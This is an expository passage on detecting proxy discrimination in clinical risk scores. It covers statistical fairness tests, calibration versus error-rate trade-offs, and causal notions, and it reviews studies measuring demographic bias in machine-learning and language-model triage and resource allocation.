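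New York's guidance would probably fail that test because it relied on inequality in general. Restoring kidney patients' waiting time is much easier to defend because it corrects a known error in the records of identifiable patients, although a court might first ask whether the original coefficient was illegal. Separate SOFA cut-offs would be hard to defend until states have tried adding age or improving the kidney measure. MELD 3.0 is safer because it adjusts for sex, and courts apply a less demanding test to sex than to race.

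Reserves based on neighbourhood don't classify anyone by race. In 2023 a federal appeals court upheld a Virginia school's race-neutral admissions policy that had changed the racial mix of its students, and the Supreme Court left that ruling in place. But in July 2025 the Justice Department warned institutions with federal funding that choosing areas for their racial make-up can be unlawful. The Social Vulnerability Index includes the share of minority residents among its 15 factors, so a hospital that wants to avoid a lawsuit would do better with an index based only on income, education, employment and housing.

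## Tests for an input that stands in for a protected trait

An auditor who suspects that a score disadvantages one group has to find the input responsible and decide whether it measures illness or stands in for a protected trait. The five tests below can help. They are listed from most to least direct evidence, so it makes sense to run them in order.

| Test | What it needs | What it can show | How it can mislead |
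|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the input with a reference | A more trustworthy measurement of the same patients | Equally ill patients get different readings | Only unusual patients may have the reference |
| Compare outcomes at equal scores | Deaths or other outcomes, by group | The same score means different risks | The outcome record may be biased |
| Remove the input | The data behind each score | How much of the gap depends on that input | Other inputs may carry the same information |
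| Predict the trait from the input | Each patient's trait | The input reveals the trait | Real symptoms reveal it too |
| Add the trait to the model | Traits, outcomes and the other inputs | The input's weight partly reflected the trait | The trait may stand in for unmeasured illness |

### A better measurement, if one exists

The EXAKT researchers compared each oximeter reading with a true value from arterial blood, so they could show a skin-tone bias without any theory about which patients ought to be sicker. No other test is as convincing, but the auditor first has to decide what the input should measure. For example, checking creatinine readings against a better blood test would reveal no problem, because the racial difference appears only when creatinine is compared with measured kidney filtration.

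Many inputs have no reference to check them against. Nobody can confirm a doctor's estimate that a patient will live for five years until five years have passed, and by then the emergency is over.

### Outcomes at equal scores

Without a reference, the auditor can check what happened to patients with the same score, as Miller and colleagues did for SOFA. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, defines calibration between groups as

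P(Y = 1 | S = s, group b) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, group w) for every score s

where Y = 1 means that the event, here death, happened.

A correction that ignores groups can widen the gap in accuracy between them. *Responsible AI for Predicting Delayed Hospital Discharge Among Older Adults* describes models that ranked patients about equally well regardless of sex, place of residence or residential instability. But the predicted probabilities were clearly less accurate for some groups, especially by sex and residential instability. The researchers then applied Platt scaling, which fits a single curve to convert raw scores into probabilities. Calibration improved overall, but the gap between groups widened because everyone got the same adjustment.

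### When calibration and equal errors conflict

Calibration also conflicts with another reasonable idea of fairness, that patients who would survive should be equally likely to avoid a "high risk" label whatever their group. Suppose a score sorts two groups of 1,400 patients into a high band and a low band.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths among 1,400 patients | 280 (20%) | 140 (10%) |
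| Deaths in the high band | 240 of 600 (40%) | 80 of 200 (40%) |
| Deaths in the low band | 40 of 800 (5%) | 60 of 1,200 (5%) |
| Survivors marked high risk | 360 of 1,120 (32%) | 120 of 1,260 (9.5%) |
| Deaths marked low risk | 40 of 280 (14%) | 60 of 140 (43%) |

The score is perfectly calibrated, since each band means the same risk in both groups. Yet a survivor in group A was more than three times as likely to carry the high-risk label as a survivor in group B. Chouldechova's formula shows why:

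FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR)

FPR is the share of survivors marked high risk, and FNR is the share of deaths marked low risk. PPV is the death rate in the high band, and p is the death rate in the whole group. The FPR is 0.25 × 1.5 × 0.857 = 32% for group A and 0.111 × 1.5 × 0.571 = 9.5% for group B. If the groups have the same PPV but different values of p, they can't have both the same FPR and the same FNR.

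Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a more general version for scores with any number of bands. Let x be the average predicted risk of a group's survivors and y the average predicted risk of those who die. In a calibrated group, the average prediction equals the death rate, so

p·y + (1 − p)·x = p, and therefore x / (1 − y) = p / (1 − p)

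If x and y are the same in both groups, p must be the same too, unless prediction is perfect, with a predicted risk of 0 for everyone who survives and 1 for everyone who dies. In the example, survivors' predicted risk averages 16% in group A and 8% in group B.

This result settled part of an argument about COMPAS, a score that US courts use to predict reoffending. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as White defendants to have been rated high-risk. Defenders of the score replied that it was calibrated. Both claims were right because the two groups reoffended at different rates, 51% for Black defendants in the data and 39% for White defendants.

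To give group B the same error rates as group A, a hospital would have to put 525 of group B's patients in the high band, of whom 120 would die. The high band would then mean a 40% risk of death in group A and a 23% risk in group B, which is the fault that Miller and colleagues found in SOFA.

Any calibrated but imperfect score has unequal error rates when one group dies more often, so unequal error rates are not evidence that an input stands in for race. Which group the errors harm more depends on how the label is used. If high-risk patients lose their place in the queue for a ventilator, the errors harm group A more. If the label instead gets patients a nurse and extra appointments, group B is harmed more, because 43% of its patients who died never qualified for that help.

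Calibration matters more than equal detection in triage that aims to save the most lives, because ventilators go to the wrong people if the score is miscalibrated. There is a good case for equal detection in a screening test such as UTICalc, a calculator for urinary infections in children, because missed infections are the main harm and treating one child does not use up another's treatment. *A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models* describes an audit of UTICalc that checked whether infected children of every race were equally likely to get a high-risk prediction.

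### Taking one input out

If the same score means different risks for different groups, the auditor can remove a suspect input, recalculate the scores and see whether the difference in risk shrinks, as it did when Ashana's team took creatinine out of SOFA. The auditor should compare the groups' outcomes at equal scores, not their average scores, because removing any illness that is more common in one group will bring the averages closer together, even if the score measured that illness perfectly.

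The result also depends on whether the auditor refits the formula after removing an input. If creatinine is removed from a fixed points system such as SOFA, the other inputs keep their weights. But a machine-learning model retrained without creatinine may recover much of the same information from diabetes, age and past dialysis, so the gap could remain even though creatinine caused it.

Two errors can also mask each other. If the oximeter and creatinine errors in SOFA-2 cancelled out at a hospital, removing creatinine would create a gap, and the auditor might wrongly conclude that creatinine was harmless.

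### Predicting the trait

An auditor can also measure how well the input predicts race. Because the AUROC averages over all patients, it can be close to 0.5, the value expected from guessing, even when the input reveals race within a small range of values.

Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, proposes a test for such pockets. The auditor splits the input into ranges, for example tenths of the patients, and finds the range in which the group's share is highest. Sharma calls this highest share the input's *proxy capacity*. The input counts as a proxy if

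max P(Z = 1 | X in R) ≥ T

where X is the input, Z = 1 means membership of the group, and R is one of the ranges.

The threshold T can't be the same for every group. If it were 95%, a group that made up half the patients would reach it in a range that was 19 times as common among members as among non-members. A group that made up 3% would need a range 614 times as common. Sharma therefore fixes this ratio, called the Bayes factor B, and calculates the threshold from the group's overall share π:

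T = Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ)

If B is 19 and a group makes up 20% of patients, the threshold is 83%. Sharma built an artificial input for such a group, and in one range of the input's values the group's share rose to about 91%. The input would still have passed the usual checks, because its AUROC was only 0.52 and its correlation 0.02. In US census data, by another common average measure, Asian and Pacific Islander people were more strongly linked to the United States as a native country than to China, India or Vietnam.

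Sharma also offers an alternative to deleting such an input. A second model learns a correction from the other inputs and adds it to the suspect one. Its training penalises both the proxy capacity that remains and the size of the correction:

loss = (remaining proxy capacity)² + λ × (average squared correction)

A smaller λ permits larger corrections, which hide the trait better but usually lose more information. In Californian income data, removing education lowered the AUROC for predicting high earners from 0.896 to 0.887. One type of correction preserved between 51% and 89% of that difference, depending on λ, when it was large enough to reduce proxy capacity noticeably. Losing some information to hide the trait may be a reasonable compromise for a loan, but a hospital that altered blood results until they stopped revealing race could misstate how ill its patients were. Sharma works for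 the lender Upstart, which funded the research and has patents pending on parts of the method.

The test examines one input at a time, so it can miss harmless-looking inputs that reveal a trait together. *Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination Law* (Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2022) describes a hypothetical company that discovers 90% of people with a certain car model, a certain postcode and a birth year between 1981 and 1987 have dark skin. The company could then discriminate against people with that combination without mentioning skin colour. An auditor should therefore also try to predict the trait from all the inputs at once.

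### Why a prediction of race proves little

Real illness can also indicate race. In Miller's intensive care data, dialysis was about 3.1 times as common in Black patients' stays as in White patients' stays. Black patients had 15% of all stays but about 35% of those with dialysis. If an auditor set B at 3, which Sharma describes as the conventional level for evidence worth reporting, the threshold would be 34%. Dialysis would then count as a proxy for race, even though a doctor would be negligent to ignore it. At B = 19, the threshold would be 77%, and the same dialysis data would pass easily.

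A more useful comparison is whether a score predicts race better than it predicts what it should. Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, turns this into a formal test. Psychologists say that a questionnaire for depression has *discriminant validity* if it does not mainly measure something else, such as anxiety. Coston applies the same requirement to algorithms:

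1. The auditor chooses one or more acceptable outcomes, such as exam results, and an unacceptable one, such as race.
2. Platt scaling converts the score into a separate probability for each outcome, using data set aside for the purpose.
3. For each person, the auditor calculates how wrong each probability was and ranks the outcomes from best to worst predicted.
4. The auditor averages the rank of the unacceptable outcome over everyone, then shuffles the outcomes within each person thousands of times to see how often chance alone gives a rank as poor.

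If chance alone would rarely produce the result, the score passes. A failure is inconclusive, because the sample may have been too small. Coston tried the test on a model that predicted first-year law school grades from an admission test and earlier grades. The model passed for gender but not for race, which it predicted with an AUROC of 0.89, compared with 0.63 for first-year grades and 0.76 for passing the bar exam. Race was the best-predicted outcome for 91% of people.

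That last figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Of the people in the data, 93% were White, so after step 2 even a score unrelated to race would appear to predict it well, because everyone would be assigned a 93% chance of being White. On log loss, the measure of error behind the 91% figure, the average error would be 0.25, compared with 0.69 for an outcome that splits people in half, such as above-median grades. Calibrating each outcome separately doesn't remove the effect of this difference, though Coston argues that it removes the effect of such differences.

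The AUROC does not depend on how common each outcome is, so the concern about the original model is real. But a second model, trained to hide race, also failed, even though its predictions correlated only weakly with race (0.10). The large White majority may explain that failure better than any fault in the model. In a hospital, a similar imbalance could make a bad score pass. If 5% of patients die and half of all patients are Black, a worthless score has an average error of 0.20 for death and 0.69 for race. An auditor could guard against this by measuring, for each outcome, how much the score improves on a guess based only on that outcome's overall frequency.

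### Adding the trait to see what moves

In the last test, the auditor fits a model twice, without the trait and then with it:

risk = a + φ·W + other inputs

risk = a′ + φ′·W + κ·A + other inputs

W is the suspect input and A is the trait. If W's coefficient changes when A enters, W was doing part of A's work in the earlier model. In ordinary linear regression, the change is

φ − φ′ = κ × δ

where δ is the difference in A that goes with one extra unit of W when the other inputs stay the same. Suppose each SOFA kidney point adds 3.0 percentage points to the predicted risk of death. With race in the model, each kidney point adds 3.3, and being Black subtracts 3. Each extra kidney point must then go with a 10-point higher chance that the patient is Black. The model without race undervalued kidney points because they partly identified patients who died less often for other reasons.

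These reasons might have nothing to do with race. If Black patients are younger and the model leaves out age, race will stand in for age and the coefficient will move anyway, so the auditor should first add age and other plausible causes. The test can also miss a fault because it assumes that a kidney point has the same effect for everyone. To find out whether kidney points predict death less well in Black patients, the auditor has to let their effect differ by race, as Miller and colleagues did.

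If the auditor has the score's full formula, the model must predict deaths rather than the score. SOFA is the sum of its six parts, so when a model predicts the SOFA total from those parts, adding race neither improves the prediction nor changes the other coefficients, however biased the parts are. Predicting the score makes sense only when the formula is secret.

Huang and Hooker (2026), in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, studied such a case and found a statistical pitfall. They used car insurance quotes from 34 Illinois companies for the same imaginary driver, a 30-year-old teacher, at addresses in 923 zip codes. The suspect input was the average cost of claims in each area, and the trait was whether most residents were non-white. The usual method detected no significant shift at any company.

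But that method treats the two fitted models as independent, although both use exactly the same prices. The uncertainty of a difference is

Var(φ − φ′) = Var(φ) + Var(φ′) − 2 Cov(φ, φ′)

and the usual method leaves out the last term. Since the two coefficients rise and fall together, this makes the shift look far more uncertain than it is. With the term included, the standard error fell by 92% on average, and the shift was significant at all 34 companies. Huang and Hooker flagged the 16 companies where it was also larger than 10%, a limit they describe as their own judgement. Their model took account of only the local cost of claims and whether the address was in Chicago, so other legitimate differences between areas could explain some of the shifts.

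### Which routes from race to the score are acceptable

All five tests describe patterns, and the same pattern can be fair or unfair depending on what caused it. Two papers from 2017 introduced ways to analyse those causes by drawing them as arrows from the trait, through other variables, to the score.

*Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, 2017) starts from graduate admissions at Berkeley, where women were accepted at a lower rate than men overall. Women had applied to more competitive departments, and within departments they did slightly better than men. Gender therefore affected admission through the choice of department. If one accepts that route as fair, department is a *resolving variable*, which Kilbertus and colleagues define as one that the trait influences "in a manner that we accept as non-discriminatory".

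An auditor can start from either of two positions, both of which rely on labels that don't come from the data. A sceptical auditor objects to every route from the trait to the score unless it passes through a variable labelled as resolving. A more benevolent auditor objects only to routes that pass through a variable labelled as a proxy.

Race can affect a patient's SOFA kidney points in several ways. Poverty or poor care can damage the kidneys over many years, and late treatment of the current illness can injure them within days. Black patients also have higher creatinine, on average, than other patients with the same filtration rate, for reasons nobody has established. An auditor who labels kidney function a resolving variable accepts the effects of race that come through kidney damage and objects only to the unexplained difference in creatinine. Someone who agrees on the medical facts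 but thinks hospitals should not hold the effects of poverty against a patient would reject that label and object to all of these effects.

Once someone has chosen the labels, the mathematics is exact. A score R shows no proxy discrimination through a proxy P if setting P to different values from outside would not change the distribution of scores:

P(R | do(P = p)) = P(R | do(P = p′)) for all p and p′

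Deleting a proxy such as insurance from a model does not always remove its effect on the score. Suppose well-insured patients have one more recorded diagnosis than equally ill patients with poor insurance, because they see doctors more often. If a model of need gives 2 points per diagnosis and ignores insurance, it still gives well-insured patients 2 extra points. To cancel those points, the model has to use insurance and subtract 2 points from well-insured patients.

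*Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) applies the idea to individuals. It defines a prediction as fair to a person if it would have been the same had that person belonged to another group, with everything the trait causes changed to match. To test this, an analyst infers the person's unobserved characteristics from the data, changes the trait and everything it affects, and checks whether the prediction changes.

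"Counterfactual Fairness" gives an example in which aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. People of one race also prefer red cars but drive no more aggressively than anyone else. An insurer that prices by car colour alone overcharges people of that race. Leaving race out creates this unfairness, and in a simple linear model the insurer can correct it by adding race. Defenders of the kidney race coefficient could make the same argument, with high creatinine in place of the red car.

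Taken strictly, this standard is very hard to use in medicine. A prediction is certain to meet the standard if it uses only facts that the trait does not influence, but race can influence blood pressure, kidney disease and even the chance of survival through poverty and poor care. Kusner and colleagues accept that a lender should not base decisions on default itself if prejudiced employers cause one group to default more often. A triage team that followed this principle might have to ignore a real difference in survival. Kusner and colleagues also mention versions that allow the trait to affect the prediction through some routes, but someone must again decide which routes to allow.

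The arrows in the causal graph are also uncertain. Kilbertus and colleagues proved that no test based only on observed data can always detect an unacceptable route, because different causes can produce identical records. If a hospital records only race, creatinine and the score, its data could look the same whether Black patients have worse kidneys or only higher creatinine. *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (2020) notes that tests for unresolved and proxy discrimination both need a valid graph. Researchers do not yet know enough to draw one for creatinine.

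### Explaining one decision

An auditor can also work backwards from a single decision. *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions* (Sonna and Grastien, 2025) defines an explanation as a minimal set of facts about a person that guarantees the decision, regardless of the person's other facts. To find one, a program removes each fact in turn and puts it back if some possible person who shares the remaining facts would get a different decision.

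They then add background knowledge, meaning rules that all real people in the data satisfy. An input is a proxy for a trait if, in some context, its value lets one deduce the trait when the context alone does not. An explanation involves proxy discrimination if it never mentions the trait but every real person the explanation fits has the same value of that trait.

In one example, a model trained on German credit data rates a man named Yahya as a good risk. The explanation lists his age, his savings, the length of his last loan, the purpose of his credit (a car) and that he is single. It does not mention gender, but only men fit it because the data contain no single woman who wanted credit for a car.

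Sonna and Grastien nevertheless conclude that the decision was fair, because a matching explanation for women, which keeps the same age, savings and loan length but replaces the facts that identify a man, leads to the same result. They argue that fairness may sometimes require using the trait or its proxies, since equal ability or need can look different in different groups. Liver scores are a medical example. A man and a woman with equally healthy kidneys have different creatinine readings, so a score that treats them alike must count those readings as equal.

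This approach suits disputes about individual patients, but it has been demonstrated only on a small, simplified model. It also requires certainty, so a set of facts that fits men 99% of the time does not count. In a small dataset, a chance gap, such as the missing single women, is treated as a rule about the world. Someone must also decide which facts in one group match which facts in another, and much of the dispute over a medical score is about that decision.

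### What the records can hide

Tests that use outcomes depend on the record of outcomes being right. In the 1980s, St George's, a London medical school, used a program that marked down women and non-white applicants because it imitated the school's past admissions decisions. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius recount that the Commission for Racial Equality found this illegal. An audit that compared the program with past decisions would have found it accurate, as would an audit that compared the care-management score with spending. Death is a safer outcome to check than a referral, a diagnosis or a bill, because it depends less on who gets a doctor's attention.

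Race is often missing from records, and Ellen and colleagues' study of SOFA-2 showed that many deaths can occur among patients whose race wasn't recorded. Lenders often estimate race from surnames and addresses, but these estimates make the groups look less distinct than they are. In Sharma's example, the estimate gives members of a group a 90% chance of belonging to it and everyone else a 10% chance. If 95% of the people in a range of values belong to the group, the share then appears to be only 86%. An estimate that uses addresses also can't fairly test an input based on addresses.

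When a group is small, an audit may find no significant difference because it has too little data. *Addressing Power of Equivalence Tests for Statistical Fairness Assessments* (Watson, Malik and colleagues, 2026) recommends that the auditor instead decide in advance how large a difference is acceptable, and pass the model only if the whole 90% confidence interval lies within that limit. Huang and Hooker take the same approach and add a third verdict, "insufficient information", for intervals too wide to support a pass or a fail.

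Meeting this standard requires a lot of data. Watson and colleagues calculated how many patients an auditor needs for an 80% chance of confirming that a fair model detects cases about equally well in two groups, with one group's detection rate between 0.8 and 1.25 times the other's. If a quarter of the patients belong to the smaller group, the auditor needs about 1,200 patients when 25% of them have the condition, 3,100 when 10% do, and 30,700 when 1% do. The Boston triage study was far too small to meet this standard.

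The same model could also pass or fail depending on whether the auditor compares the cases it finds or the cases it misses. If it detects 75% of cases in one group and 90% in the other, the ratio of detection rates is 0.83, which is within the limit. But its miss rates are 25% and 10%, a ratio of 2.5.

Treatment can also change the outcome an auditor uses to test a score. Coston raises this problem for COMPAS, since nobody can observe whether a defendant who stayed in jail would have reoffended outside. In a hospital, suppose 100 Black and 100 White patients each have a 20% risk of death, and a drug halves it. If 80 of the White patients and 40 of the Black patients get the drug, about 12 White and 16 Black patients die. A score that gave every patient a 20% risk was right about how ill they were before treatment, but it now seems to underestimate Black patients' risk relative to White patients'.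 If the hospital raises Black patients' risk scores to match the deaths and then gives ventilators to the patients at lowest risk, Black patients lose priority because they got less treatment. The auditor can reduce this error by comparing patients who had the same treatment, provided that doctors did not choose whom to treat for reasons missing from the records.

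## How AI models acquire the same faults

Most medical scores have formulas short enough to print, so a critic of the 2009 kidney equation could point to the factor of 1.159. A machine-learning model may have thousands of inputs and millions of weights, none of which anyone chose by hand. Even if race is not an input, the model can treat equally ill patients differently by race, because other inputs carry information about race and the training records contain errors from earlier instruments and decisions.

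### Weak proxies that add up

Sharma notes that even very weak proxies can reveal a protected trait when combined. Suppose 15% of a hospital's patients are Black, and ten facts in the records are each 1.5 times as common among Black patients as among others. One of these facts raises the chance that a patient is Black from 15% to 21%. If the facts are independent, all ten together raise it to 91%, because they multiply the odds by 1.5^10, or about 58. In real records, facts overlap, as postcode and insurance do, so each adds less, but a hospital record contains far more than ten facts.

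Training adjusts a model's weights to reduce its prediction errors. If Black patients in the records had different outcomes for a reason missing from the data, giving weight to a combination of inputs that tracks race will reduce those errors. The effect resembles a race coefficient, but it is spread over so many inputs that deleting any one may barely change it.

Medical images can carry information about race that radiologists can't see. In 2022 Judy Gichoya and colleagues trained models to identify patients' self-reported race from X-rays, with AUROCs of 0.91 to 0.99. Differences in body size and disease explained little of this performance. The study showed that diagnostic models could use race, but not that they do. In 2024 a team led by Yuzhe Yang at MIT found that diagnostic models whose internal calculations encoded more demographic information tended to have larger gaps in accuracy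 between groups. Corrections for these gaps worked at the hospitals that supplied the training images but often failed elsewhere.

### Records of earlier decisions

A model also needs an outcome to predict, and hospital records often contain only what staff decided. *A Bayesian Model for Multi-stage Censoring* (2025) estimated that men entered intensive care once their risk of death reached 4.5%, but women only once it reached 5.1%. A model that perfectly predicted these admissions would recommend a bed for a man with a 4.8% risk but not for a woman with the same risk. The gap may have an innocent cause, such as more women arriving when the unit was nearly full, but the model would still copy it.

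Researchers can use this copying to study the people who made the decisions. *Auditing Sex/Gender Disparities in Emergency Triage with LLM-based Paired Comparisons* (2025) describes how to train a language model to imitate human triage and then give it pairs of cases that differ only in the patient's sex. Guerra-Adames and colleagues made this kind of comparison on more than 150,000 emergency admissions in Bordeaux. The same case got a less urgent rating about 2.1% more often when the patient was a woman, according to *EQUITRIAGE* (Young and Matthews, 2026).

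Missing tests can also mislead a model. In *Potential source of bias in AI models*, Abu Hussein, Pradhan and colleagues (2025) examined who gets tested for lactate, a blood marker of severe sepsis. If staff test one group less often and the model treats a missing result as normal, patients in that group will look healthier than they are.

### From an oxygen reading to a missed alert

A deterioration model predicts which ward patients will soon become critically ill, and SpO2 is an obvious input. The first row of the table shows how often an SpO2 reading hid a true saturation below 88% in the 2020 comparison of oximeters with arterial samples. Suppose that 20% of patients with this hidden lack of oxygen deteriorate, compared with 5% of the others, and that 15% of patients are Black and the rest White.

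| Patients with readings of 92% to 96% | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden lack of oxygen (measured) | 11.7% | 3.6% |
| True risk of deterioration | 6.8% | 5.5% |
| Risk predicted by a model that sees only SpO2 | 5.7% | 5.7% |
| Error | 1.0 point too low | 0.2 points too high |

If the hospital sets its alert at 6%, none of these patients triggers it, although the average Black patient's risk is above 6%. More data from the same hospital would not help, because the prediction is already right for the average patient. Better oximeters alone would not be enough either, because the model would still apply the pattern it learned from the old oximeters' readings.

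A model with more inputs might correct part of the error by assigning higher risks to patients whose other data resemble those of Black patients. An auditor who removed those proxies for race would bring the error back. The liver score poses the same difficulty with sex, although its correction is written down and the model's is not.

The error becomes harder to find if the outcome record depends on the same oximeter. Suppose the model predicts transfers to intensive care, and staff who trust the oximeter transfer only half of the deteriorating patients whose low oxygen it misses. The recorded transfer rates are then 5.6% for Black patients and 5.2% for White patients, and the model predicts 5.2% for everyone. An audit that compares predictions with transfers would find that the model understates Black patients' risk by 0.3 percentage points, when the true figure is 1.5.

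### Thirty-two facts about a patient

Language models can read free text, so any remark in a patient's notes may affect their answers. In *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables*, Zhang (2026) tested 32 such remarks on 220 emergency visits to a Boston hospital. OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini, a small model, rated each case on the Emergency Severity Index, which US emergency departments use to sort patients from 1 (most urgent) to 5.

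The 32 proxy variables included insurance, mode of arrival, neighbourhood crime and the time of day. For each one, Zhang wrote a favourable and an unfavourable sentence with help from ChatGPT. For insurance, the favourable sentence described a patient with private cover, and the unfavourable one described an uninsured patient who had put off care because of the cost. The model rated every visit with neither sentence, with the favourable one and with the unfavourable one, while the vital signs and main complaint stayed the same.

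For three quarters of the variables, the average rating differed significantly between the two sentences. For some variables, both sentences moved the rating in the same direction, which suggests the model reacted more to the topic than to what the sentence said about it. Zhang charts the shifts but doesn't give their sizes in numbers, and a statistically significant shift can be small.

Some of the sentences also contain medical information, and a model's response to that information is not necessarily a fault. A patient who has delayed care may be sicker, and the unfavourable sentence about employment mentions frequent fatigue.

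Among patients nurses judged equally urgent, White patients were more likely than Black patients to have come by ambulance. The model gave more urgent ratings to patients who came by ambulance, so on average it would put White patients ahead of equally ill Black patients, even if nobody mentioned race. This assumes that the nurses' ratings were fair.

Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026) measured such effects in *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*. They added one line at a time to 352 records of children's emergency visits and tested ten models that hospitals can run on their own computers. They instructed the models to ignore race, insurance and other social details. The table shows how often an added line changed the rating from one of the models, Qwen2.5-7B.

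| Line added to the record | Less urgent | More urgent |
|---|---|---|
| White | 8.8% | 7.1% |
| Black | 10.5% | 8.5% |
| Speaks English | 14.2% | 4.8% |
| Needs an interpreter | 8.8% | 17.1% |
| Commercial insurance | 18.5% | 1.4% |
| No insurance | 14.5% | 5.1% |
| Came by private vehicle | 14.8% | 11.1% |
| Came by ambulance, with advance notice | 5.4% | 27.6% |

The word "White" alone changed about 16% of ratings and "Black" about 19%, so most of the change came from adding a line, whichever race it named. The model gave identical answers when the researchers repeated a prompt, so the changes were not random variation. The ambulance line had a much larger effect than race, and some of that effect may be justified, because crews usually call ahead about very sick patients.

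Across all the added lines, this model's ratings moved by an average of 0.17 levels. Size and medical training did not reliably help. MedGemma-27B-IT, a larger medical model from Google, changed its ratings 41% of the time, by an average of 0.84 levels overall. The most stable model was a version of Qwen2.5-7B that Aljohani and colleagues had trained further on triage cases, which changed only 5.3% of its ratings. It still responded to new information, giving a more urgent rating in every case when they added that the child was having a seizure. But it had learned from nurses' ratings, so it could still have copied the nurses' biases even if it ignored the added lines.

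### Changing only race or sex

In 2023 Omiye and colleagues asked four commercial chatbots nine questions about race in medicine, five times each. Every chatbot gave some answers based on discredited ideas about race, and some repeated the old kidney equation along with the claim that Black people have more muscle. HospiMedica International's *Study Reveals Persistent Race and Gender Bias in Medical AI Models* (2026) reports that researchers at Flinders University in Australia found stereotypes in medical scenarios generated by two newer reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1. That finding doesn't show whether current chatbots still give the old equation.

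Later experiments tested decisions about individual patients. In 2025 Omar and colleagues gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 versions with different social details. According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, the models more often recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessment for patients described as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. Some LGBTQIA+ groups got mental health recommendations six to seven times as often as other patients. High-income patients got more recommendations for advanced scans. Extra recommendations can harm patients if they lead to unnecessary invasive procedures.

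*EQUITRIAGE* compared AI models' ratings on 9,346 pairs of emergency cases that differed only in the patient's sex and first name. The urgency rating changed in 9.9% of pairs with GPT-4.1-Nano and in 43.8% with Nemotron-3-Super. Nemotron's changes, though frequent, went almost equally in both directions, while DeepSeek-V3.1 gave the woman the less urgent rating 2.15 times as often as the man.

Removing name, sex and age cut Gemini-3-Flash's rate of changed ratings from 11.7% to 0.5%, about the same as when the researchers repeated an identical prompt. Removing all three also eliminated DeepSeek's bias against women, but when the researchers removed only name and sex, women still got the less urgent rating 1.25 times as often as men. A calibration check would not have revealed this bias, because DeepSeek's ratings matched actual hospital admissions about equally well for both sexes.

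Changing race has had smaller effects on triage. *Disparity Laundering* (2026) found that changing a patient's race moved five models' ratings by at least one level in 6.2% to 10.6% of cases. When the ratings were wrong, Black patients were more often the ones rated too urgent, but the counts were small, ranging from 7 to 0 in one model to 14 to 2 in another.

The largest null result concerns pain, which doctors have long undertreated in Black patients. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) tested 17 models, including one released in October 2026. The models rated patients' pain from 0 to 10 and recommended treatment. Some prompts stated the patient's race and sex, and others implied them through names. After correcting for the number of tests, the researchers found no significant difference in any of 1,386 comparisons with a White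 man. On 50 cases written by a clinician, they could rule out any difference in pain ratings larger than about a quarter of a point.

The evidence on opioids is less precise. A few differences were significant under a less strict correction within a single model, and all of them favoured Black patients. For example, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with reasoning on offered opioids to Black men 10 percentage points more often than to White men. The choice of model mattered far more, since the share of answers recommending the high dose for a White man ranged from 6% to 93% across models.

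Details of a test can create or hide an effect. In a pilot, the prompt included the patient's own pain score, and the models mostly copied it, so no bias could have appeared. In another test, one model seemed to rate every other group's pain higher than White men's. Nearly all of that difference came from Greg Baker, one of the two names used for White men. A study that used only that name for White men might have reported a bias against them.

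*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026), by Vohra and Ravikiran, also found little effect from names. None of its 36 planned comparisons in hiring, lending and medical triage was statistically significant after correction. Having the models rank candidates together instead of rating them one at a time made about as much difference as changing the names.

Unlike the older scores, recent models seem more likely to favour Black patients than to disadvantage them when a prompt states race. Young and Matthews suggest that companies' safety training may cause this, but did not test it. Most of the commercial models in these experiments were small or had been superseded by late 2026, so the results may not hold for the strongest current models.

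These experiments also can't detect the oximeter fault. They give the Black patient and the White patient the same SpO2 and treat identical ratings as fair, although at the same reading the Black patient is more likely to have low blood oxygen. A model could therefore pass every such test and still underestimate the Black patient's risk, and a model that rated the Black patient as slightly more urgent would fail even though its answer might be more accurate.

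### Choosing between two patients

Social details can have much larger effects when a model has to choose one patient over another. In *Social Status and Clinical Resource Allocation by a Large Language Model*, Gandhi and Balas (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5 chat model make 30,618 of these choices, allocating scarce services such as a place with a complex care team or a quick specialist appointment. They told the model that both patients had identical need, prognosis and expected benefit.

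The model had an estimated 66% chance of choosing a Black patient over an otherwise identical White patient, and an 81% chance of choosing an Indigenous patient over a White one. If race had no effect, both figures would be 50%. The model had a 31% chance of choosing a senior professional over an hourly worker, and a 32% chance of choosing a major donor to the hospital over someone who had given nothing. It also chose whichever patient came first in the prompt 77% of the time.

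The model also gave each patient a priority score from 0 to 100, and Black patients scored about 13 points higher than White patients. The model had to choose someone, but breaking a tie would not require such a large gap. A more likely explanation is that the prompt showed two patients who differed only in social details, which made those details seem like the basis for the choice.

An experiment in *Same Facts, Different Updates* (Gibson, Crosse and colleagues, 2026) supports this explanation. In a task similar to allocating the last intensive care bed, the researchers asked GPT-5.2 and three other models how strongly they favoured each of two patients for one remaining treatment slot. Person A had an 85% chance of successful treatment and Person B had 82.5%, and success would give either of them about 20 quality-adjusted life years. The researchers then added a sentence contrasting the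 two patients socially and asked again.

All four models moved towards Person B if the sentence described B as a primary caregiver or as coming from a lower-income background. They tended to move away from B if B was the older patient, and sex had no meaningful effect. The models moved less when B's chance of success was 78.75%, and hardly at all when the gap in expected benefit was ten times as large as in the original case. In half of the 32 comparisons, the size of the shift depended on whether the model could see its own first answer. Gibson and colleagues think the models assumed that new information should matter because it had been added. Irrelevant additions, such as whether a case number was odd or even, had no such effect.

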